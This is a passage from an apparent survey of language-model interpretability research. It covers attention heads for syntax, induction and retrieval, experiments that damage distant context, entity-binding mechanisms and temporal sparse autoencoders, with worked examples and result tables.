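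The amount of training text seemed to matter less than it did for English constructions. In mGPT, a model trained on 61 languages, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues compared each language's overall transfer with its number of training documents. The correlation was 0.23 for grammatical number, 0.20 for filler-gap sentences and 0.72 for gender. Transfer correlated more strongly with a language's average similarity to the others, at 0.59, 0.75 and 0.85. These figures come from only 7 to 13 languages, and the correlation between training documents and transfer for gender is too high to rule out an effect of training data.

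The researchers also checked for overfitting by testing whether the directions work for words they were not trained to predict. Directions trained on "is" and "are" carried over to "has" and "have", including in other languages. The filler-gap directions did less well, and at most positions their effect in other languages with new continuations was not significantly larger than with random words. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues attribute this to the small number of languages and to very high scores within each language, which make the transfer look weaker by comparison. The directions may also depend partly on the particular articles and punctuation in the training sentences, as Kumon and Yanaka's results for English would suggest.

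## Attention heads that link words, repetitions and distant passages

Kumon and Yanaka used patching to find the three heads that handle filler-gap sentences. An older method that takes less compute is to read the attention weights, which show where each head takes its information from. Researchers have used it to look for heads that follow grammatical relations, continue repeated phrases or retrieve facts from far back in a text. The weights don't show whether the model's output depends on this information, so the more convincing studies also switch the heads off.

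### Reading the weights

At position $i$, the softmax function turns a head's scores $s_{ij}$ for the tokens $j$ into weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_l \exp(s_{il})}$$

Suppose BERT processes "She bought an old lamp". At "lamp", one head gives a score of 4 to "bought", 2 to the separator token that BERT adds at the end of a text, 1 to "old", and 0 to each of the other four tokens. These scores give weights of 0.79 for "bought", 0.11 for the separator, 0.04 for "old" and about 0.01 for each of the rest. A researcher who goes by the largest weight would say that this head links an object to its verb.

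A head's attention weights must add up to one, so it has to attend to something even when a sentence lacks the relation it usually follows. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found that the separator token often receives the unneeded weight. They examined all 144 heads of the 12-layer BERT on 1,000 extracts from Wikipedia. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention went to separators, although an even spread would give them about 1/64. In one head, objects attended to their verbs while most other words attended to a separator. From layer 5 on, small changes to the weight on separators hardly affected BERT's output. A large weight can therefore mean that the head is doing nothing useful at that position.

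The architecture gives two more reasons for caution. A head passes on a transformed copy of the vector it attends to, and if that copy is close to zero, even a large weight adds little. The state at "bought" in layer 8 also already contains information from other words, so a head that attends to this position may be collecting information about those words rather than the verb.

### Heads that follow one grammatical relation

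To test the heads on grammar, Clark and colleagues used newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank. For every word, they took the other word with the largest weight as the head's guess, and checked it against the annotated tree. They compared each head with a baseline that always guesses the word at a fixed distance. For objects, the best such guess is the word two places to the left, which is right for "bought a lamp" and wrong for "bought an old lamp". The table gives the accuracy of the best head for each relation:

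| Relation | Best head (%) | Fixed distance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Particle and verb ("gave up") | 99.1 | 91.4 |
| Article and noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Object and verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Possessor and noun | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun and modifying noun ("news report") | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject and verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The result for objects is remarkable for a model that was never trained on annotated trees. But the 70.4 percent for modifying nouns is no better than guessing the next word. Subjects, which matter for "The keys to the old cabinet are", have one of the smaller advantages over the baseline, and these figures don't separate sentences with an attractor from easier ones.

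No single head comes close to capturing all the relations in a sentence. The best head across all relations beats the baseline by only 8 points. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) confirmed this on the larger BERT and on RoBERTa in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* They built a complete tree from each head's weights, using the spanning-tree method also used in structural probes. The trees were only slightly better than those made by linking neighbouring words in a chain, even though they gave the algorithm the top word of the correct tree.

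Htut and colleagues also replicated the specialised heads. The best head for objects was right in 86.4 percent of cases, compared with 12.9 percent for the best head in a BERT with random weights, so picking the best of several hundred heads can't explain the result. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, also from 2019, looked for links of meaning instead of syntax. It found two heads with high weights between a word that evokes a situation and the participants in that situation, even after excluding pairs less than two tokens apart.

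Grammatical information could still be spread over many heads. Clark and colleagues trained a probe that added up the attention weights from all 144 heads, with each head's importance depending on the two words being linked. It linked 77 percent of words to the correct grammatical parent. Some of that accuracy comes from the fixed word vectors the probe also received, which carry information about which words tend to go together. But the probe clearly outperformed a version that used the attention weights of a largely random BERT.

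### Do the weights explain the output?

These accuracies show that attention patterns match grammatical relations, but in 2019 researchers began to dispute whether the patterns explain what a model does. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that they mostly don't. They reasoned that if a word's attention weight explained the output, a very different set of weights should produce a different output.

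One of Jain and Wallace's examples is a negative film review containing the words "what a waste of time". The trained model put a large attention weight on "waste", which seems to explain why it classified the review as negative. Jain and Wallace then searched for alternative weights and found a set that emphasised "was" but produced almost the same output. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output for this review by a median of only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across many datasets, the weights correlated only modestly with how much the output depended on each word.

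Most of these tests used LSTMs that read the text in both directions, with one attention step on top. In such a network, the state at "was" already contains information about "waste", so moving attention weight from one to the other may change the output little. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, the weights matched the importance of the words more closely. On film reviews, the average rank correlation between the two was about 0.65, compared with 0.37 for the LSTM. Transformer layers also mix information between positions, so the same objection applies to them in principle, but these correlations can't be assumed to hold for them.

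Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test must consider the whole model, not only its attention weights. They found that alternative weights did poorly on a simple diagnostic test even when they left the output unchanged. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out that neither side has settled the matter theoretically. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, argue that the formal case against attention as explanation contains errors. They isolate the part of the attention weights that affects the output and show that it has a causal role in tasks that require context.

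Ablation tests more directly whether a particular head matters. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) describes a common design in which researchers zero the output of selected heads, leave their weights unchanged, and do the same to an equal number of random heads as a control. An earlier study of a translation model, reviewed in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), found that only a small share of heads followed grammatical relations and similar patterns, and that removing the unimportant heads did little harm to the translations. No ablation test accompanies the figures for BERT's object head, so they do not show whether BERT would fill in blanks any worse without that head.

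### How a head continues a repeated phrase

The mechanism for repetition is better understood, because researchers have worked out how two heads cooperate. If every word is one token, an induction head can complete the second mention of "the Harlow Street footbridge" in the news report from the first section as follows:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at "footbridge" attends to the word before it and adds a record to the residual stream: the preceding token was "Street".
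2. In a later layer, at the second "Street", the induction head computes a query for positions whose record says "Street". The first "footbridge" has this record, so it gets a large weight.
3. The induction head copies the identity of "footbridge" to the second "Street", which raises the score of "footbridge" as the next token.

The second head uses the first head's output, so the mechanism normally needs two layers. It works for any pair of tokens, including pairs the model has never seen together. But in its simplest form it matches only the last token, so an intervening "Mill Street market" would compete with the footbridge. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes more elaborate versions that match several preceding tokens. It also reports signs of another route in GPT-2, where the first head attends to the earlier copy of the current token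 and retrieves its position, and the induction head then attends to the token after that copy.

Researchers identify these heads with random tokens, where grammar and knowledge of the world are of no help. They take $s$ random tokens, repeat the sequence without its last token, and average the weights on the tokens that should come next:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{s-1} \sum_{i=1}^{s-1} a_{s+i,\,i+1}$$

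In the sequence "lamp seven green lamp seven", an induction head should attend from the second "lamp" to the first "seven" and from the second "seven" to "green". If those attention weights are 0.9 and 0.7, the score is their average, 0.8. Olsson and colleagues also require that the head make the attended token more likely, since a head could attend to the right token but pass on something else.

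### What induction heads contribute

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most of a large model's ability to use its context. They measured this ability by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In nearly all their models the difference was about 0.4 nats, so the correct token was typically about 1.5 times as probable at the later position.

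Their best evidence comes from small models. In models with only attention layers, ablating the induction heads removed almost all of the advantage. Another experiment changed the architecture, so that every key mixed information about a token with information about its predecessor:

$$k'_j = \beta k_j + (1 - \beta) k_{j-1}$$

The model learns $\beta$, which lies between 0 and 1. With these keys, an induction head no longer needs a previous-token head, so one layer should be enough to form one. One-layer models usually gained little from a longer context, but with these keys they improved as deeper models do. Olsson and colleagues call their ablations of small models with feed-forward steps only suggestive, and they ran none on their largest models. For the largest models, the evidence is mainly correlational. For example, induction heads appear at about the time in training when the use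 of context improves.

Later work has narrowed the claim, because using context can also mean learning a task from examples. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model should answer "Cairo", which it can't copy from the prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average from unshuffled prompts and measured how much more probable the correct answer became.

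Yin and Steinhardt tested 12 decoders with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Ablating induction heads harmed performance on few-shot tasks, as earlier studies had reported. But the same heads often show both induction and function-vector behavior, and most function-vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90 percent of all heads. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the strongest function-vector heads, ablating induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters did about as little harm as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the induction heads still seriously harmed performance.

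The order was reversed on Olsson and colleagues' own measure. In models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads for predicting the 500th token, although the gap narrowed as models grew. So the two studies disagree more about how much induction heads contribute to a model's use of context than about what those heads do.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, intervened during training instead. They trained a model with a billion parameters in the usual way, and another that was not trained to predict tokens that completed a word pair already seen in the same context. This rule excluded 31.7 percent of all tokens, which shows how repetitive text is, but that share includes pairs such as "of the", which a model can predict without looking back at the earlier occurrence.

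The second model was 66 percent less accurate than the normal model at continuing random repeated sequences. On 34 tasks that require new answers, it scored 19.5 percent and the normal model 20.6. Some of the normal model's successes came from copying, because the correct answer to a question sometimes appeared among the examples. When Şahin and colleagues prevented this, the second model scored 22.1 percent and the normal model 15.1. In a shorter run, excluding the same number of random tokens hardly affected copying, so the effect depended on which tokens were excluded. The second model still had some weak induction heads, and the main comparison rests on one training run of each kind. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that a model needs strong copying heads before it can learn tasks from examples.

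None of this weakens the case for induction heads in text that does repeat itself, so they are an attractive explanation for factor 297, Yun and colleagues' BERT feature for repeated phrases. BERT has at least some of the parts that induction heads rely on. Clark and colleagues found four heads that give more than half of their attention to the previous token, and five that do the same for the next token. But nobody has shown a link between induction heads and factor 297, and Olsson and colleagues studied only decoders.

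An induction head has to find the word that followed the earlier copy, whereas a feature for repetition only has to register that an earlier copy exists. A head that attends from a word to its previous occurrence, like the first head in the GPT-2 route, would be enough to detect the repetition. A simple test would be to ablate such heads in BERT and measure factor 297 at the second copy of a song title.

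### Retrieval heads

Answering a question about a long document requires finding a passage that the question may not repeat word for word. Wu and colleagues looked for heads that do this with a test called needle in a haystack. They hide a short answer in long, irrelevant text and ask the model for it. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, give the formula for their score:

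$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{(g_h,\,k) \in T} \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Here $T$ is the set of tests, $k$ is the hidden answer and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copies. A token counts as copied if the model produces it while the head's largest weight is on that token in the text. If the answer has ten different tokens and the head copies six, it scores 0.6 on that test. Heads with an average score above a threshold, such as 0.1, count as retrieval heads. *DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that they make up less than 5 percent of all heads.

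The score doesn't separate retrieval heads cleanly from induction heads. Once the model has produced the first word of the hidden answer, an ordinary induction head can attend to the second word, then the third, and so get a high score. Only the first word requires the model to connect the question with the right passage.

Switching retrieval heads off makes models worse at tasks that depend on the context, as Ma and Okazaki report from earlier work. Their own method, RetMask, turns this damage into training material. They have a model answer ordinary requests twice, once normally and once with its retrieval heads zeroed, then train it to prefer the normal answers. In a control, they zero the same number of other heads instead. The table gives scores for Llama-3.1-8B on a benchmark with inputs of 128,000 tokens:

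| Task | Before training | Other heads zeroed | Retrieval heads zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial recall | 95.13 | 96.69 | 95.44 |
| Answers with citations | 3.09 | 3.45 | 5.25 |
| Ranking passages | 13.73 | 11.38 | 18.16 |
| Questions on retrieved texts | 58.58 | 59.00 | 59.71 |
| Questions on long documents | 42.69 | 40.93 | 43.84 |
| Learning from many examples | 83.80 | 84.28 | 84.92 |
| Summaries | 27.81 | 34.62 | 33.45 |
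| Average | 46.40 | 47.19 | 48.68 |

The average gain is 2.28 points, but zeroing other heads also gives a gain of 0.79, so about 1.5 points are specific to retrieval heads. The clearest gains are in citing and ranking passages, where the model has to identify the right part of its input. Summaries improved most in absolute terms, but zeroing other heads improved them even more. This result therefore gives no sign that retrieval heads are especially important for summarizing, which depends largely on rephrasing.

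The effect was weaker in Qwen3-8B. At 128,000 tokens its score rose from 44.73 to 45.62, but it reached 45.86 when the comparison answers were made by zeroing random heads instead. Ma and Okazaki attribute this to retrieval being less concentrated in a few heads in Qwen3 than in Llama. RetMask also trains the whole model, so even a gain specific to zeroing retrieval heads doesn't show that those heads themselves improved.

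In 2025, Zhang and colleagues proposed a different criterion that doesn't require copying. Their query-focused retrieval heads are the ones that attend most strongly from a question to the relevant part of the text, in examples from realistic tasks. Ye and colleagues studied these heads in Qwen3-8B with a task where the model follows a path through a long list of connections. At each step, it must find the one entry that starts from its current location. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, accuracy on a single step dropped from over 90 percent to about 20 percent.

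Even in the longest lists, the heads still ranked the right entry in the top 5 percent by attention at most steps. But the attention it received fell sharply, because the weights were spread over many more tokens. The model therefore seems to fail less because the heads miss the entry than because they give it too little weight.

DySCO, which Ye and colleagues built on this finding, corrects the attention weights as the model generates text. Before each new token, it uses the query-focused heads to select the most relevant tokens in the context, then adds $\log \beta$ to their scores in every head. For example, if $\beta$ is 3 and the only selected token has a weight of 0.1, its weight triples relative to the others and becomes $0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9) = 0.25$. The method needs no training. On two tests of long-context reasoning with 128,000 tokens, it improved Qwen3-8B's results by up to 25 percent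 in relative terms, while adding an estimated 4 to 6 percent more computation.

This is good evidence that what the heads select is useful to the rest of the model. It is weaker evidence about reasoning in general, because each step in the path task is a look-up of the kind an induction head performs. The model sees a location and has to supply what followed it earlier. The task is hard because the model must do this repeatedly, with a new target each time.

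### Paraphrase and reference

Some heads that pass the copying test also match text that isn't identical. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found an induction head that follows a translation. When the model processes a French sentence after its English version, the head attends to the English word whose equivalent should come next, jumping back and forth where the word order differs. On random tokens it scored 0.85 for finding the right position but 0.20 for copying, so later layers probably have to process its output. Another head put about 65 percent of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type in lists with lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3". Both examples were hand-picked, and neither was tested by ablation. They show that the same head can copy and match text that isn't identical, but they don't show how many heads do both.

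References are harder to link, because "it" has no wording in common with the noun it stands for. Clark and colleagues found a BERT head that linked a mention to an earlier mention of the same person or thing 65 percent of the time. Always choosing the nearest mention with the same main word was right 52 percent of the time, and a system of hand-written rules was right 69 percent of the time. For pronouns alone, the head reached 64 percent. The texts were at most 128 tokens long, so the test covers references to a previous sentence better than those to a previous page.

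Translation can test whether a model uses such links. In "I bought a lamp. It was expensive", the German word for "it" has to be "sie", because "Lampe" is feminine. After "I bought a table", it has to be "er". In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) gave models several translations that differed in one word and checked whether the correct one was the most probable. They then forced single heads to put either 99 percent or 1 percent of their attention on a chosen word and measured the change in accuracy.

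Maka and colleagues used gradients to select the most promising heads and tested only those, because a full search would have taken thousands of runs per model. This let them cover four models, translation from English into four languages, and several kinds of ambiguity. EuroLLM 1.7B chose the right German pronoun in 83.14 percent of cases, and forcing one head to attend from the pronoun to the earlier noun's translation raised this by 3.00 percentage points. A few heads were useful for several relations and languages, which the researchers take as a sign of general-purpose heads. Their results for formality and word endings were not statistically significant.

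Other heads put large weights on the expected words, but changing those weights made no measurable difference to accuracy, so large weights alone do not show that a head is essential. One of these heads attends from the German pronoun to the English one. Maka and colleagues varied its attention from 1 to 99 percent, and accuracy stayed within the margin of error. They suspect that other heads act as backups by supplying the same information.

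The pronoun study did not measure retrieval scores, so it is unknown whether the heads that help with pronouns are also the ones that copy. Ablating the heads selected by the needle test and repeating the pronoun test would show how much the two groups overlap.

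## What hidden states keep of distant text

An attention head can fetch a fact from far back in a text only if the hidden state there contains it in a form that a later query can match. Whatever the head fetches then becomes part of the state at the new position. The oldest way to study what this adds is to damage the distant text and measure how much worse the predictions get, without looking inside the model.

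### Damaging the distant text

O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, trained models with GPT-2's architecture from scratch on about 103 million words of English Wikipedia. One model had at most 512 tokens of context, and another had 512 more in front of these. For each kind of damage, they trained a further model whose extra 512 tokens were damaged in that way. Their score is the share of the benefit that the damage removes:

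$$A = \frac{L_{\text{damaged}} - L_{\text{intact}}}{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

$L$ is the average prediction loss on new text, so lower is better. If the loss is 3.00 without the extra text, 2.96 with it and 2.98 with a damaged version, the damage removed half the benefit. The real differences were about this small. Lengthening the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by roughly 4 percent.

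| Damage to the 512 distant tokens | Benefit lost over the next 256 tokens (%) | Benefit lost over the 256 after that (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All words shuffled | 41 | 84 |
| Groups of three words shuffled | 31 | 50 |
| Words shuffled within groups of three | 14 | 41 |
| Whole sentences shuffled | 17 | 14 |
| Replaced by earlier text from the same article | 55 | 69 |
| Only names and quantities kept | 39 | 31 |

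The first row addresses the "Paris" and "France" problem from the first section, where a model benefits from distant words without using anything about their arrangement. At the greater distance, shuffling all the words left only 16 percent of the benefit. Earlier text from the same article was also a poor substitute, so a shared topic is not enough. The benefit depends on the order of words within sentences and hardly at all on the order of the sentences. This would fit a model that copies phrases, since shuffling sentences leaves "the Harlow Street footbridge" intact, while shuffling words breaks it up.

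Deleting words did less harm. With only the nouns left, the models lost 20 percent of the benefit at the shorter distance, and with nouns and verbs they lost 13 percent. At the greater distance, models given only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs did better than the model with the intact text. Deletion can't add information, so O'Connor and Andreas suspect it reduced overfitting. The intact model was therefore not the best possible benchmark, so all the percentages at that distance are less exact than they look. The abstract also oversimplifies by putting the loss from shuffling words within sentences below 15 percent, because the loss was 55 percent at the greater distance.

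*Multi-scale Transformer Language Models* (2020) shuffled the first 256 of 512 tokens for a model that had already finished training, and found a minimal effect more than 50 tokens away. This is compatible with the first row, because 84 percent of a very small benefit is also a small change in the loss. A drawback of damaging text only at test time is that a model may do badly simply because it has never seen such text. When O'Connor and Andreas tried this, deleting words clearly hurt the predictions, although models trained on the same deletions had lost little.

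These results come from natural text, but the models were small, with windows of about 1,000 tokens. The results are also averages over all tokens. Most tokens don't depend on text from 300 words back, so the few that depend on it completely, such as the second mention of "footbridge", barely affect the average.

### Which name goes with which fact

To answer the question in "Ann has the pie, Bob has the cake. Who has the cake?" the model has to record which name and which food belong together, which researchers call binding. An unordered list of these words would fit the answer "Ann" as well as "Bob".

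Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model adds the same kind of label, a binding ID, to the states of both members of a pair. The state for the $k$-th food $a$ would then be

$$h = f(a) + b(k)$$

where $f(a)$ stands for the food and $b(k)$ for the label. Suppose the third number in each state is the label, with 1 for the first pair and −1 for the second. "Pie" could then be (2, 0, 1) and "cake" (0, 2, −1). To answer the question, the model would look for a name with the label −1 and find "Bob". Adding (0, 0, −2) to "pie" and subtracting it from "cake" exchanges the labels and leaves the foods unchanged, so the answer should become "Ann".

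Feng and Steinhardt carried out this exchange in LLaMA-30B. A typical text places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the question asks which city one of them lives in. They estimated the difference between the labels by averaging over 500 samples. The table shows how often the model still gave the original answer:

| Change | Asked about the first person (%) | Asked about the second person (%) |
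|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| Labels of the countries exchanged | 0 | 3 |
| Labels of the people exchanged | 0 | 1 |
| Both exchanged | 97 | 99 |
| Random vectors of the same length | 97–98 | 100 |

The fourth row is the most convincing because the two edits cancel out, whereas two edits that merely damaged the states would do more harm than one. The labels also carry over between tasks. In texts with three pairs, where guessing gives 33 percent, labels taken from sentences about coloured shapes gave 71 percent accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88 percent for the task's own labels. Labels from short biographies gave only 47 percent. Feng and Steinhardt also describe a question-answering task where the model binds in a different way, so the mechanism is not universal.

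### Looking back twice

The labels might simply stand for "first" and "second". Feng and Steinhardt found that changing the encoded positions of the finished states hardly affected the answers, but this doesn't rule out that possibility, because a model could compute the order in early layers, store it in the states, and no longer need the positions.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found labels of this type in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Their stories have two characters who each fill a container with a drink, and the question asks what one of them believes a container holds. While the model processes the story, it has no access to the question. According to Prakash and colleagues, it prepares for the question by storing references, which they call ordering IDs, and later uses them in two steps:

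1. The token for each drink receives copies of the ordering IDs of its character and container. When the question names a character and a container, the last token receives copies of their IDs too. Attention matches the two sets and brings back the drink's own ordering ID, such as "first drink".
2. Attention then uses this ID to find the drink itself and copies its identity to the last token.

Each step is called a lookback. A patching experiment can test whether the state at the last token contains the answer itself or only the answer's position in the text. Suppose the model processes "Ann has the pie, Bob has the cake. What does Bob have?" and we replace the state at the last token with the one from "Bob has the tart, Ann has the soup. What does Bob have?" If the inserted state already contains the answer, the model should produce "tart". If it contains only "first food", the model should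 produce "pie", which is wrong for both texts.

In the drink stories, states from layers 34 to 52 had the second effect, and states from after layer 56 had the first. A theory in which attention fetches the answer directly would not predict a drink that is wrong in both stories, so that result is strong evidence for an intermediate step. But the evidence is narrow. Each test used 80 short template stories, and the model had answered all of them correctly, so the tests don't show what goes wrong when a model confuses two characters.

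When the story also includes a statement that one character can see the other, a third lookback appears to bring in information about the observed character. Prakash and colleagues could not establish exactly what it retrieves because the stories had only two characters.

### Position, content and pointers

With two pairs, every pair is either the first or the last. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, show that these are the easy cases. They tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on template texts with up to 20 groups of two or three items, and found three ways of looking up an answer:

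- Position: the model looks for the second group, for instance.
- Content: it looks for the group that contains the word in the question, such as "Bob".
- Pointer: it follows a reference to the answer word itself.

The pointer is necessary because a decoder's state at each word can include information only from that word and earlier ones. In "Bob has the cake", the state at "cake" can include "Bob", so a search for "Bob" can find the cake. But the state at "Bob" cannot include "cake". To answer "Who has the cake?", the model therefore needs a reference back to "Bob", which it can store at "cake" and retrieve when the question mentions the cake.

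In normal use all three methods lead to the same answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of texts that make them disagree. In an example adapted from theirs, the first text is "Ann has ale, Joe has jam, Pete has pie, Tim has tea. What does Tim have?" The second is "Joe has ale, Ann has pie, Pete has jam, Tim has tea. What does Ann have?" They take the state at the last token of the second text, just before the model retrieves the answer, and insert it into the first:

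| What the inserted state refers to | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|
| The second pair | jam |
| The pair with Ann | ale |
| The word "pie" | pie |

"Pie" is also the answer to the second question, so the inserted state might contain the answer rather than a pointer. To check, they changed the second text so that its answer was a word missing from the first, such as "cod". The model did not produce the missing word, which suggests that the state held a pointer to a word that the first text lacked. The model did produce the word when they inserted a state from one layer later, so it can give an answer that isn't in its text.

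With 20 groups, position determined the answer when it referred to the first or last group, but in only about 20 percent of cases when it referred to the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups close to that position, which suggests that the positional information was only approximate. Content and pointers made up for this. Content mattered most when the answer was the last item in its group, and pointers when it was the first. In the two models where Gur-Arieh and colleagues varied the number of groups from 3 to 20, position became steadily less reliable in the middle as they added groups.

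They summarise this in a formula for the score of group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i = i_R]$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups indicated by position, content and pointer. A bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The position term is a bell curve that is wider for groups in the middle. The other two weights also vary with the group. The formula's probabilities matched Gemma-2-2B's with an average score of 0.95, where 1 means identical. Using only an exact position scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 from giving every group the same probability.

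The comparison overstates the importance of the two added methods. A bell curve for position, without content or pointers, already scores about 0.76 on average, so much of the improvement comes from allowing the position to be imprecise.

These figures don't measure accuracy on the task, because the texts were designed to make the methods give conflicting answers. When position agreed with either of the other methods, the model consistently gave the answer they indicated. Accuracy does fall in longer lists, as the path-following task in the previous section showed for Qwen3-8B, but that study did not test for these three methods.

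Gur-Arieh and colleagues lengthened the texts by putting neutral sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the groups. At 10,000 tokens, content had less influence on Gemma-2-2B's answers, and position had become nearly useless throughout the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest this could explain why models often overlook facts in the middle of a long input. However, the filler mentions no other people or objects, so the model has fewer chances to confuse one person or object with another than it would in a real document of that length.

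### Features that change slowly

Binding lets a model store a fact where it first appeared and retrieve it when needed. Other information, such as the topic or the style, is useful at almost every token, so it would make sense for the hidden states to carry it along. An ordinary SAE can find passage-level features, as the BERT study did with biographies, but its training objective does not favour features that stay active from one token to the next. The objective adds up a separate error and a separate penalty for each token, so shuffling the hidden states would not change the total.

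Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, add such a reward. They reserve 20 percent of the features for high-level information. These features have to reconstruct the hidden state as well as they can on their own, and the remaining 80 percent fill in what they miss. A further term compares the high-level activations $z_t$ at one token with those at the token before, across a batch of $N$ texts:

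$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp\big(s(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)})\big)}{\sum_{j} \exp\big(s(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)})\big)}$$

The function $s$ is cosine similarity, and training also adds the same expression with the roles of the two tokens swapped. Suppose the batch has two texts, and a token has a similarity of 0.9 to its own predecessor and 0.1 to the token from the other text. The fraction is then 0.69 and the loss 0.37. If the features were the same everywhere, both similarities would be 1, the fraction would be 0.5 and the loss would be 0.69. A low loss therefore requires features that are stable within a text and differ between texts.

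Bhalla and colleagues trained these SAEs on natural text, using Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They measured smoothness by each feature's largest jump between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the hidden state. In Gemma, the average was 0.10 for the high-level features and 0.15 for the others. In an SAE with the same split but without the new term, it was 0.15 for the high-level features and 0.12 for the others. But across the whole dictionary, the new SAE's score was 0.13, the same as a standard one's. The new term seems to separate slow-changing features from fast-changing ones without making the dictionary smoother overall.

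To get a better idea of what the two groups contain, the researchers trained probes on exam questions to identify the subject of the question, the question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. The new SAEs did better than earlier types on subject and question, and about as well on part of speech. The high-level features specialised in subject and question, and the low-level ones in part of speech. Replacing the contrast between texts with a simple penalty on change lowered Pythia's accuracy by 7 percentage points for the subject and 10 for the question. The subject result is more informative, because recognising the question is close to what the new term trains for.

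Training compares tokens only a short distance apart, either neighbours or, in one variant, tokens up to 25 apart. That variant was 11 points better at recognising the question but 10 points worse on part of speech. Bhalla and colleagues also joined four unrelated texts, including a letter by Darwin and an article on *Animal Farm*. Most of the strongest features switched on or off where the texts met, but some stayed active in the next text. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the model's hidden states still contained information from the earlier text, though this is a single example.

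Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, start from the hidden states themselves. In natural text, combinations of the states at the previous 500 tokens accounted for up to 80 percent of the variance in the current state. Some overlap is inevitable, since 500 random directions would already capture about 22 percent of a random vector with 2,304 numbers, but 80 percent is far more than that. Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, therefore divides each state into two parts:

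$$x_t \approx D\,(z_{p,t} + z_{n,t})$$

The predictable part $z_{p,t}$ is a weighted average of codes from earlier tokens, and a learned attention step sets the weights. The novel part $z_{n,t}$ is an ordinary sparse code for whatever remains. Only the novel part has to be sparse, so the description of the context can become more detailed as the text goes on.

Trained on Gemma-2-2B, the method reconstructed hidden states about as well as standard SAEs. Lubana and colleagues then split the states into a slowly changing and a quickly changing component and compared each with the codes, on a scale from 0 to 1:

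| Code | Similarity to slow component | Similarity to fast component |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Standard SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |

The separation is clear, but the design makes it likely, because an average over earlier tokens usually changes slowly whatever it contains. The predictable part made up 74 to 81 percent of the reconstruction by size but explained only 11 to 17 percent of the variance. So much of it may be a large component that all the states share, like the dominant directions that disturb ordinary SAEs, and may have little to do with the passage.

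A test on 50 short stories written by GPT-5 is more informative about content. The predictable codes were much more similar for two tokens from the same event than for tokens from different events, while the novel codes and standard SAEs showed little similarity even within an event. But tokens from the same event are also closer together, so a code that only changed slowly through the text would show some of the same pattern.

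Lubana and colleagues also claim that the predictable part captures grammar. They tested sentences like "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb. In this part, "The old" and "man" were about as similar as the subject and verb in "The sailors man the boat", which they take as a sign of the correct reading. But Gemma is a decoder, so its codes for "The old man" can't depend on later words, where the first evidence that "man" is a verb appears. The codes must be identical to those for the same words in "The old man slept", so their similarity can't show which reading the model has reached.

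## How these structures form during training

Most of the studies so far examined finished models. Researchers can use a finished model to identify which heads or features it relies on, but not when they arose or whether one had to exist before another could develop. To study this, they analyse checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. The Pythia models suit this work because 154 checkpoints of each model are public, from the random starting weights to step 143,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens.

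A researcher first plots how a behaviour, such as choosing "are" after "The keys to the old cabinet", and an internal structure, such as a head that attends to "keys", develop during training. If both appear at step 1,000, they may be connected. But a model improves at almost everything early in training, so unrelated skills often appear together. Only an intervention can show that the behaviour depends on the structure.

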